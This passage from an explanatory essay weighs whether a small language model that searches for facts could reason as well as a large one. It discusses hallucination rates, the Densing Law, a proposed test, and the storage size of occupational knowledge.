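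However, this looks more like a fault of training than of size. For GPT-5 mini and nano, OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-5, the figure was only 3 to 4 per cent. The earlier GPT-4.1, a much more knowledgeable model, gave wrong answers 98 to 99 per cent of the time. A small model can evidently be trained to answer "I don't know", which is most of what it needs to decide when to search.

The Densing Law offers some support too. If it continued to hold, a billion-parameter model would match DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores on tests of skill about three years after V4 Pro's release. That would take nearly eleven doublings, while the original study covered about seven at most, and the trend might well slow first. Matching those scores also wouldn't show that the small model could do human work as well, because the tests usually supply everything a question needs on a single page. Much human work requires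 gathering dozens of scattered facts, and a model that has to look up each one may miss connections that a more knowledgeable model would notice.

A good test of Karpathy's proposal would be to give a small model and a large one the same documents and search tools, then set them long tasks in an unfamiliar field. If the small model did as well, the large one's extra parameters would mostly be storing facts. If it did much worse despite having access to the facts, reasoning would need more than a billion parameters.

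Lookup also moves information out of the core without reducing the total. The expertise of every occupation, at roughly 180,000 MB, would fit on an ordinary disk next to the core, but it would make up about 99 per cent of the combined system. This library can fairly be left out when comparing the core with a person who also uses a library, since a person's library isn't part of their brain. A machine that has to work without any outside source needs room for the library as well.
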